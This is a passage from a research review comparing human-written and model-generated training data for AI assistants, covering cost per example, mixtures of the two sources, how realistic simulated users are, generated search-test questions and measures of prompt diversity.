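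There is less evidence for open-ended writing. To build HSS-Synth, Peng and colleagues took documents from the web and had a model write an instruction that each document could answer. They then trained one model with the documents as replies and another with model-written replies. The model trained on the documents was unsure of many more tokens when tested, which suggests that the documents were harder to learn from. But those documents weren't written in answer to requests, and a model had already cleaned up their language, so they are a poor substitute for a person's reply to a question. A more direct test would keep OpenAssistant's prompts and replace only the volunteers' replies with a current model's, but none of these experiments did this.

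## How much human data is worth paying for?

Comparisons with equal numbers of examples don't account for the main advantage of having a model write training data, its low cost. With $1,000, a project can pay people for about 770 preference examples or have models produce about 98,000. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested which option gives the better model for the same money. For budgets up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human dataset they tried. At $13,000, the best human data did better than synthetic data in two of six cases.

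Both purchases consist of preference data, so the results don't show what human-written instructions are worth on their own. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that a few human-written questions, claims and answers can greatly improve a large synthetic set. Banerjee and colleagues gained nothing by mixing human and synthetic data, but the two studies tested very different mixtures, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

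### What one example costs

Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human example at $1.30, based on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For that paper, crowdworkers held 38,961 conversations with Anthropic's models, trying to provoke harmful replies. The collection cost at least $60,000, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation, depending on which count of conversations one uses. The $1.30 figure is a little low even for that project, since most workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. But workers chose between two replies at every turn, so one conversation could yield several comparisons. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human preference at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and of a model preference at less than one cent.

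The synthetic price comes from counting tokens and applying a commercial provider's rates:

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompts and replies | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging the pairs | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Finished pairs | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Pairs for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |

Judging accounts for almost the whole cost because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. The replies were shown in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. On helpfulness, the average vote matched the majority 92 per cent of the time. A single vote per pair would have cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been noisier.

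### What each budget bought

The experiment used three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two tasks: giving helpful replies in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT wrote conversations or posts as randomly chosen personas, such as people with particular jobs or interests. It then wrote two candidate replies or summaries for each, and Qwen3-32B picked the better of the two.

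Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the preferred replies and then ran direct preference optimization on the pairs. They trained every configuration twice, on different samples. They tested each trained model on 2,048 new prompts, and another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared its replies with the ones people had preferred in the original dataset.

Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came with the first $200 to $400 of spending, or about 20,000 to 39,000 examples. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, while Olmo's fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000. Over the same interval, the share of Olmo's replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. All the examples came from one small generator and one judge, so later ones probably taught the models little new.

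HelpSteer3, the best human source, barely moved the models from their untrained level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which pays for 10,000 examples, it raised Llama and Qwen, but not Olmo, above their best results with synthetic data.

Human data never caught up on summarisation. Llama's best win rate was 59 per cent with human data and 72 per cent with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise before training, and a small amount of human data made it worse:

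| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 |
| 230 | $300 | 20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. The other two models had almost none of this skill before training.

Human data caught up with synthetic data on helpfulness somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000, but the experiment included no human budgets in between, so the crossing point could be $4,000 or $12,000. According to the paper's summary, human data needs about a hundred times the synthetic budget to catch up, but $13,000 is only 33 to 65 times the synthetic budget of $200 to $400.

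The human curve may also start flat partly because the training settings were the same for every budget. The models went through the data twice in batches of 16. The 76 human examples bought for $100 therefore allowed only about ten updates of the model's weights in each stage of training, compared with more than 12,000 for the $1,000 synthetic set. A project with only a few hundred good examples would probably train on them for longer.

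The tests favoured the synthetic data in other ways too. The helpfulness prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker conversations, and the generator was given a conversation from that dataset as an example of format and length. A filter matched the lengths of the synthetic conversations to HH-RLHF's, while HelpSteer3's examples are almost six times as long on average. On summarisation, the judge that labelled the training data and the judge that scored the results had largely the same instructions, including one to give little weight to polished sentences or the poster's tone, both of which human labellers may have cared about.

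It is also unclear how well the summarisation scores reflect human taste. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with each other on only 60 per cent of the summary comparisons, when chance agreement would be about 50 per cent. The judge agreed with one of them 78 per cent of the time and with the other 66 per cent. The usual preference for long replies does not explain the advantage of synthetic data, since models trained on it wrote the shorter replies on both tasks.

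### Why the human datasets differed

The benefit of human data depended on the dataset. HelpSteer3 improved the models steadily as the budget grew, but a dataset of Reddit votes made all three perform worse than they had before training.

The Reddit dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), was built from existing comments and their scores. According to Stanford's description, a script collected pairs of comments under the same post in 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. If the later comment had the higher score, the script marked it as preferred. It left out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because that comment might only have been visible for longer. This produced 385,000 preferences without any paid annotators.

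The timing rule removes one source of error but not the others. Reddit shows the current score, which influences how the next person votes, and jokes and local customs also earn votes. According to the dataset description, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. Banerjee and colleagues kept only four question-and-answer forums, required the winning comment to have more than twice the loser's score and took one pair per post, but SHP still did badly. Because they fine-tuned on the winning comments, the models also learned to write like forum users, which may have hurt their performance as much as the unreliable votes did.

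*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the much more careful process used to create HelpSteer3. The dataset's 40,476 examples cover general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Banerjee and colleagues used only the general part, whose prompts came from WildChat. For each example, three to five paid annotators independently judged which of two replies was better, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the example if even those were far apart.

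HelpSteer3's advantage may come partly from the models that wrote its replies. There were 17, some far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that generated the synthetic data. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies is therefore distillation from those models, with people choosing which replies to copy. People wrote all the replies in SHP, which was the worst source. This fits the earlier finding that who writes the replies matters a great deal. Because the sources differ in who wrote the replies, the experiment cannot isolate the value of human judgement. To do that, people and a model would each have to label the same set of pairs.

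HH-RLHF scored between the two, even though the helpfulness test came from the same dataset. Matching the test was evidently not enough to put it first, perhaps because the models that wrote the dataset's replies in 2022 were weak. But an appendix lists HH-RLHF as a source for testing and formatting only, which conflicts with the reported training results, so this comparison calls for some caution.

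### What the price leaves out

At $15 an hour, California's minimum wage in 2022, $1.30 pays for about five minutes of work. A general HelpSteer3 example has roughly a thousand words (about 6,000 characters) of conversation and replies, and at least three people have to read it. Each would have less than two minutes, which isn't enough to read the text, let alone check facts and write a reason. More than half of these annotators were in the United States, so low wages elsewhere cannot explain the difference. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but the true cost of data like HelpSteer3 is probably several times higher. At $10 an example, the 10,000 examples that beat synthetic data would cost $100,000.

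An open project may also pay nothing, since HelpSteer3 is free to download and its licence allows commercial use. The $1.30 is the estimated cost of commissioning new data of this type, so it matters most to a project that needs a new language, subject or set of models. Volunteers can lower that cost, though not to zero, because a project like OpenAssistant still needs people to run and moderate its website.

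The synthetic price also leaves out human work, because it covers only the cost of running the generator and the judge, which other organisations had already trained to follow instructions. People had also supplied the HH-RLHF conversation used as a template and the sample Reddit post used as the template for summaries. A project deciding what to buy today can ignore these past costs, because the models are available whatever it decides. But the result doesn't show that a good assistant could be built without human data.

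This comparison leaves out training costs for both kinds of data. Training on a hundred times as many examples takes about a hundred times as much computing if the examples are similar in length, so comparing only annotation budgets overstates the advantage of synthetic data.

The small generator was probably the synthetic data's main weakness. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might raise the ceiling. By their figures, generating the helpfulness data took only 1.5 per cent of the total cost, so a generator ten times as expensive would have raised the total by about 13 per cent. They used open models so that others could repeat the experiment, but a project that wanted the best result would choose a stronger generator. Human data could then overtake synthetic data only at a cost well beyond $13,000, or not at all.

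### A few human examples in a synthetic set

Ashok and May kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human ones with synthetic ones. They did this for two tasks, checking a claim against a supplied text and answering a question about a supplied text, with four datasets for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the synthetic claims, questions and answers from the same texts that the human annotators had used, and every request included three human examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture and tested it on human-written examples.

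Replacing up to 90 per cent of the human data usually did little harm, but replacing the rest did much more. The table gives scores on the question-answering datasets by BLEU, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a human reference, from 0 to 100:

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
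| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

A closer test of the last few per cent of human data mostly used training sets of 5,000 examples. Including 125 human examples raised the average score over three runs by about 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairyTaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA. The same pattern appeared with other writer and student models, but it was less reliable with only 1,000 examples in total.

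One possible reason is that a few examples are enough to show what an answer in a given dataset should look like. GPT-3.5's answers were longer than the human ones and closer to the wording of the text, and BLEU penalises answers that differ in form from the reference. Format can't be the whole explanation, since human examples also helped with true-or-false claims, where answer length doesn't matter. But each dataset also has its own conventions about what counts as true, which a few examples could also show.

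When Ashok and May trained models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third, those trained on human data still scored 5.6 to 7.4 points higher than those trained on synthetic data. But accuracy fell steadily as the synthetic share rose, and going from 75 to 100 per cent synthetic lowered it by at most 3 points. A few human examples had an outsized effect only when they came from the same dataset as the test.

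Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes $x$ and fitted a curve to the scores:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score $y^*$ and solved for the size of a purely synthetic set that would reach it, $x^* = \exp\big((y^* - a_0)/a_1\big)$. Dividing the extra synthetic examples by 200 gives a break-even price. Human examples are the better purchase if each costs less than that many synthetic ones:

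| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, one human example costs as much as about 127 synthetic ones for helpfulness and 67 for summarisation. Human data would be worth paying for only on FairyTaleQA at the first ratio, and on WANLI as well at the second. These ratios are a rough guide, because question answering doesn't need 32-vote judging and its synthetic examples should cost far less. The estimates are also unstable, because each further gain on a logarithmic curve requires multiplying the amount of data. The mean for FairyTaleQA is 281,951, almost eight times the median. Ashok and May don't take such figures literally, but read them as a sign that human data may sometimes lead to scores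 that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Banerjee and colleagues tested mixtures with a $13,000 budget, dividing the money between people and models in ratios from 95:5 to 99:1. In nearly every case, the average result was worse than with the better source alone, and sometimes worse than with either source alone. They concluded that a project does better to use only one source.

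These ratios sound like almost purely human data, but they describe dollars, not examples. If $h$ is the human share of the examples and $c_h$ and $c_s$ are the prices of a human and a synthetic example, the human share of the budget is

$$\alpha = \frac{h\,c_h}{h\,c_h + (1-h)\,c_s}$$

If 2.5 per cent of the examples in a helpfulness set were human, the share that worked for Ashok and May, they would take up about 77 per cent of the budget. At 10 per cent, they would take up about 93 per cent. The lowest share of the budget that Banerjee and colleagues spent on human data was 95 per cent, which buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones, so 13 per cent of the examples were human. When they spent 99 per cent of the budget on human data, 44 per cent of the examples were human. For summarisation, the human share of examples ranged from 22 to 60 per cent. The mixtures in the 2026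 experiment therefore all fall outside the range where Ashok and May found the largest benefit.

The two studies also set different standards for success. Ashok and May asked whether a mixture beats purely synthetic data, and it did. Banerjee and colleagues required a mixture to beat the better of the two pure sources. Ashok and May's mixtures with 90 per cent synthetic data would also have failed that test on three of the four question-answering datasets, where they scored below the all-human set. The test is slightly harsh, because it uses the best synthetic result from five budgets.

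The source of the examples also matters. Ashok and May's 125 examples came from the same dataset as the test and showed the model exactly what a correct answer looks like. HelpSteer3's examples came from a different source than the HH-RLHF test. This mismatch resembles the case where Ashok and May found no outsized effect.

The hardest results to reconcile are those where a mixture did worse than either source alone. Llama's mixed summarisation models won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, below the 59 and 72 per cent won by the models trained on a single source. Summary length may help explain this. Summaries averaged 213 tokens from models trained on human data and 92 from those trained on synthetic data, but only 37 from the mixed models. Combining two styles apparently produced a third that was worse. Ashok and May largely avoided this risk by having GPT-3.5 imitate human examples from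 the same dataset.

The studies don't contradict each other, but neither tested whether adding a hundred or so human examples to a large synthetic set makes it better for training a general assistant, the question an open project would most like answered. At $1.30 each, 125 examples would cost $162.50.

Other experiments give no single best proportion. *Knowledge Distillation for Low-Resource Open-source Text-to-SQL Model* (2026) reports experiments on turning questions into database queries, with 5,000 training examples in every run. Mixing human and synthetic data worked better than using either alone. The best synthetic share was 20 to 40 per cent for specialised databases, such as medical records, and 40 to 80 per cent for general ones. Scores dropped sharply without any human data, partly because the generator then had no information about which kinds of query people tend to ask. In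 *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), by contrast, performance declined gradually as the generated share rose, on two tasks and with three models.

### Choosing where people help most

These experiments mostly add human examples at random, but a project can choose which ones to pay for. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labels a whole preference dataset and people then relabel selected comparisons over several rounds. With human labels on 6 per cent of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. With 7 per cent of the Reddit summaries labelled by people, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Accuracy here means agreement with human preferences, so the measure favours human labels. Even so, at $1.30 for a human label and one cent for a model's, having the model label everything and people relabel 6 per cent costs about 9 cents per comparison, a fifteenth of the price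 of having people label everything.

Lambert's rule of thumb suggests why this can work. He describes synthetic preferences as "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that a model's judgments are consistent but repeat the same mistakes. More votes from the same model reduce the noise but not the bias, which people can correct where it is visible. He advises projects to start with AI feedback and expects larger ones to add human feedback later, which matches the shape of the 2026 cost curves.

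The value of human labels also depends on the information and tools annotators have. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of labelling similar sets of preference data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a model's notes on what each task required, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading language models. HelpSteer3 prohibited annotators from using language models so that its judgements would be purely human, but the most independent labels may not be the most useful.

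## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In the budget comparison, a small Llama model wrote both sides of each synthetic conversation. A model that writes the user's side is called a user simulator. Its messages can each look human but still misrepresent users as a group. Some people state every requirement at the start, while others type three words and correct the assistant later. If a simulator wrote only detailed requests, however believable, the assistant would have no examples of short ones to learn from.

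Simulated users are realistic to the extent that each kind of behaviour occurs as often among them as among real users. A simulator has low precision if it does things that real users rarely do, such as thanking the assistant after every answer, and low recall if it never does things that they often do, such as giving curt orders. By this standard, even the best simulators of 2026 are far from realistic. A few experiments suggest that training with more realistic simulators produces better assistants, but the evidence is limited.

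### Turning the conversation around

Simulated users are usually assistant models told to act as users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM, specifically to play the user. It learns from the same kind of conversations as an assistant model, but the loss is computed on the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The training data was 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, the log of a free public chatbot. The model learned when to end a conversation from a special marker placed after the last reply.

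During training, UserLM was also given a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o had written from the full conversation. The summary lets researchers steer UserLM towards a chosen task. Naous and colleagues kept it vague because a simulator that receives all the details merely repeats them.

They compared UserLM, which has 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o acting as a user:

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
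|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening prompts | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector (%) | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stays in the user's role (%) | 38.9 | 94.0 | |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |

In the test of whether a simulated user stays in its role, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually dropped the role and answered the question.

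Naous and colleagues also had each simulator work through 65 mathematics and programming tasks with an assistant, again GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic. It may be, but no human users attempted the same tasks for comparison. UserLM also often added demands that were not in the original task, which may have made the assistant fail by confusing it in ways that real users would not.

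### Measuring the gap

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of real and simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, each with a summary of the user's goal, and gave the goals to 24 simulators. Of these, 22 were general-purpose models told to act as users, and two were trained to simulate users. Each simulator used these goals in new conversations with the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.

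A language model next described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, on six facets:

- **Requests:** how fully the user specifies the task, and whether the goal comes all at once or in pieces.
- **Responses:** whether the user accepts, corrects or ignores what the assistant wrote.
- **Context:** what background the user gives, and when.
- **Communication style:** tone, length, formatting and politeness.
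- **DAMSL dialog acts:** what each message does in the conversation, such as making a claim, giving an order or rejecting a proposal.
- **SGD dialog acts:** a simpler classification of the same moves with 12 labels, including "inform", "negate" and "thank".

The descriptions could not mention the subject, so that two impatient users would look alike even if one wanted a script and the other a poem. Mehri and colleagues turned each description into an embedding and used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort real and simulated users together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

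$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M(c) = \frac{P(c)+Q(c)}{2}$$

With natural logarithms, the score is 0 when the shares are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no cluster contains both kinds of user.

Suppose there are only two clusters, terse users and chatty ones. If 80 per cent of real users are terse but only 10 per cent of simulated ones are, $M$ is 45 per cent terse and 55 per cent chatty. The first sum is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.55)$, or about 0.26, and the second is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.55)$, or about 0.29. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.28. If the terse shares were 90 and 5 per cent instead, the divergence would be about 0.43.

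The divergence rises with either kind of failure. To separate the two failures, Mehri and colleagues also compared $P$ and $Q$ directly in each direction. One direction penalises missing behaviour and the other invented behaviour. The two scores were close for most simulators, so both failures were common.

Fifteen graduate students tested whether the clusters were meaningful. They read two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The ranking of simulators also hardly changed with the number of clusters.

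The size of the gap depends on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead, the coding score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, fell from 0.246 to 0.059. They attribute the drop to shared subject matter, since the real and simulated users had the same goals. That is a good reason to use descriptions, but it means the result depends on what one language model includes in its descriptions of users.

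### How far the simulators are from real users

For a baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different WildChat user had a similar goal. The table gives this baseline and the divergence from real users for seven of the simulators:

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
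| HumanLM-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The best simulators scored about 0.25 on coding and between 0.41 and 0.48 on writing. UserLM had the best writing score, but it had probably trained on some of the test conversations, because they came from its developers' cleaned version of WildChat. HumanLM-opinion, the other trained simulator, matched the leading commercial models on coding with only 8 billion parameters.

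Some of the gap may come from differences in the conditions rather than from the simulators. The real users were talking to ChatGPT in its early years, while the simulated users were talking to a much newer assistant, which may have given them less to correct. A real user may also have had a draft or a broken program, whereas the simulator had only a summary of the goal. Neither difference affects the baseline, so a simulator could not be expected to meet that standard.

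Larger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter one. Many simulators resembled each other more than they resembled people, so combining two helped only when they behaved differently, and then only slightly. The best pairs scored 0.226 on coding and 0.401 on writing.

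### Too polite and too talkative

The separate facets show where simulators go wrong. These are the coding scores:

| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| DAMSL dialog acts | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
| SGD dialog acts | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.505 |

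Gemini came fairly close to real users in what it asked for and the background it gave, but it did much worse on style and on the two sets of conversational moves. Even two groups of real users differ by 0.32 on the SGD facet, where the figures look worst, so only the difference beyond 0.32 should be attributed to the simulator. UserLM did better on style, as expected of a model trained on people's own messages.

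On coding, Gemini reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It missed terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders, and it added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom include. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 238,636 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 14 per cent criticised the assistant's last reply and 1.3 per cent praised it.

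Training as an assistant may itself make simulated users less like real ones. Developers tune assistants to be thorough, agreeable and clear, and typical users don't stay any of these for long. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base model Qwen3.5-4B-Base diverged less from real users than its tuned version did (0.557 versus 0.609). The test covered only one pair of models on one task, but Naous and colleagues found something similar in the UserLM experiments, where they got a better fit to human messages by starting from a base model than from a tuned one.

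### Customers following a script

Mehri and colleagues' reference users all came from one website, where programmers were probably overrepresented compared with the general public. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 set tasks, such as booking a one-way flight, and had 31 simulators do the same. Their index scores each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of how closely it matched the human participants: four of behaviour, one of how often the assistant succeeded, and one of how users rated the assistant.

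Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and UserLM scored only 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models listed with it. UserLM evidently did not carry over what it learned from WildChat to customer service. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people complained. This behavior made the assistant's job easier and inflated its success rate.

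Training can improve simulators' scores on such measures. In *MIMESIS* (2026), training a simulator to show 13 kinds of realistic behaviour raised its score on an index of this type from 73.9 to 80.2.

### Generated questions in search tests

Two 2026 studies on retrieval systems found a similar mismatch in single questions. These systems search a collection of documents and have a model answer from what they find. Developers often test them on questions that a model has generated from the documents.

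*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with real ones for a student chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's NotebookLM generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and students surveyed gave 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One student wrote "Timetable?". Every generated question had an answer in the documents, but 49 per cent of the students' questions could not be matched to a page because they were ambiguous or required live or personal information.

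The search systems put the right page in their top five results for 82 to 90 per cent of the generated questions, and for 53 to 55 per cent of the students' questions that had a right page. Always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would have done as well on the students' questions. The system that scored best on the generated questions was no better than the others on the students' questions, and was up to eight times slower.

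Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared real queries from the search logs of the Danish national encyclopedia with three sets of generated ones. The real queries averaged 7 words, while the averages for the generated sets were between 10 and 20. Over 90 per cent of the generated queries seemed to need a language model to expand or rewrite them before the search, compared with 27.8 per cent of the real ones. A gap remained even after a model shortened the generated queries to keywords. The most powerful rewriting method raised the share of queries for which the system found sources by 33 percentage points for the shortened queries, but by only 14 points for the real ones.

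The results show that generated questions can mislead developers testing a system, but they don't show that such questions make bad training data, because neither team trained an assistant. The generators were also working from documents, and NotebookLM had no instruction to imitate a hurried student. Still, a training set with the same bias would contain few questions that call for an assistant to ask what the user means or to admit that it cannot know the answer.

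### Whether realism makes a better assistant

For years, researchers have trained user simulators on human conversations and used them to train assistants. *PlatoLM* (2023) trained a simulator on 20,000 ShareGPT conversations, had it question ChatGPT, and trained a new assistant on the resulting dialogues. This work doesn't show that more realistic simulators produce better assistants, because showing that requires an experiment that changes only the simulator.

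Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran such an experiment. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user, with the same LLM judges scoring the conversations. They then compared each copy with the original assistant on WildBench, a set of difficult conversations from WildChat. For two of the copies, they also had people judge:

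| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A model told to act as a user | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same, but with real opening prompts | 59.9 | |
| The same, with real openings and varied personas | 61.3 | |
| A model trained on WildChat users | 68.4 | 58.1 |

In the human test, 283 paid participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. Training an assistant against the role-playing model had no detectable effect on their choices, but training one against the WildChat model made them more likely to choose its replies. In a direct comparison of the two, participants chose the assistant trained against the WildChat model 57.3 per cent of the time.

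The human result combines two changes, because conversations with the WildChat model also began with real prompts. On WildBench, an assistant trained with real opening prompts alone beat the one trained with the plain role-player in 55.2 per cent of comparisons. Adding realistic follow-ups produced an assistant that beat that one in 60.0 per cent. Using a larger model to simulate the user brought a significant gain when the model was trained on WildChat, but not when it was the role-player. The benefit was greatest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the assistant handles the user.

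A later experiment found a much smaller benefit from training simulators on real conversations. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators, starting each conversation from a real opening prompt. On WildBench, the assistant met 28.8 per cent of the requirements before training and 39.8 per cent after training with a role-playing simulator. With simulators trained on WildChat and the same judge, it met 40.6 to 41.1 per cent. That is only 0.8 to 1.3 points higher, and repeated runs of a single model varied by up to a point, so nearly all of the gain came from training with any simulated user at all. Suh and colleagues used larger simulators, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, although their 7-billion-parameter WildChat simulator did almost as well as their 14-billion-parameter one.

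The WildBench results are limited because the trained simulators and the test both come from WildChat, so the test favors resemblance to that website's users in particular. The main evidence from outside WildChat comes from the 283 participants, who did only writing tasks. Both experiments also used reinforcement learning. The closest evidence for supervised fine-tuning is the modest advantage Ma and colleagues found for logged prompts over Magpie's, which concerns opening requests and not how users follow up.

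### Volunteers who play the user

OpenAssistant's prompts came from volunteers, but they too were playing the role of a user. None of these studies measured how closely such volunteers resemble people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. Some developers have assumed that the two groups are alike. The user simulator in *KAUCUS* (2024), for example, learned from OpenAssistant's conversations and Anthropic's crowdworker data. The one in *ChatBench* (2025) learned from study participants whom researchers had asked to work through exam questions with a chatbot.

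OpenAssistant's volunteers may not have behaved like real users. The guidelines ruled out typing errors and some other real behaviour, and different volunteers could write successive user messages in a conversation. A real user who gets a useless answer still has the original problem, so they reword the request or complain, while a volunteer who picks up a stranger's conversation only needs to think of something plausible to write next. Follow-ups are therefore probably less realistic than opening prompts, and on WildBench realistic follow-ups brought at least as much benefit as real openings.

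The volunteers did resemble ShareGPT's users in vocabulary. The customer-service study is also mildly encouraging, because people acting out a script still behaved quite unlike the models. They grew frustrated and held back information without being told to. But Zhou and colleagues compared their participants only with one another and with simulators, not with real customers, and the participants may have behaved alike because they followed the same script.

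A volunteer project could copy the Warsaw survey's method. Kucia and Gawlik asked students for questions they had recently needed answered, not for questions that someone might ask. The students may have tidied up their questions when recalling them, but the questions were still short and vague, and about half had no answer in the documents. OpenAssistant's reviewers might well have rejected a question like "Timetable?" as a poor prompt.

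## Which source is more diverse?

To get a wide range of prompts, OpenAssistant asked its volunteers to vary their phrasing, and Self-Instruct rejected instructions that resembled earlier ones. Which source is more diverse depends on the kind of diversity. Human prompts are usually more varied in wording, but the best generated sets match them in range of subjects, and generated prompts are often harder. Neither source covers more than a few of the world's languages well. Generated sets also tend to become less varied when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output.

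### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers often measure variety of wording with Self-BLEU, which compares each text in a set with all the others and averages the overlap in short word sequences. A high score means the texts share a lot of wording. Like Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter, Self-BLEU cannot detect when two differently worded texts describe the same task.

To compare the tasks themselves, researchers use embeddings. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes 10,000 instructions from each dataset and calculates

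$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of instruction $i$, $N$ is the number of instructions, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated texts. Embeddings reflect the subject as well as the task, so a request to summarise a text about whales lies far from a request to summarise one about tax law. The average also hides how many kinds of prompt there are. A set made of two unrelated prompts, each copied thousands of times, scores about 0.5. So does a set of entirely different prompts in which every pair has a cosine of 0.5. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), which introduced the SynthQuestions dataset, adds a measure called the Vendi Score, which rises with the number of distinct groups.

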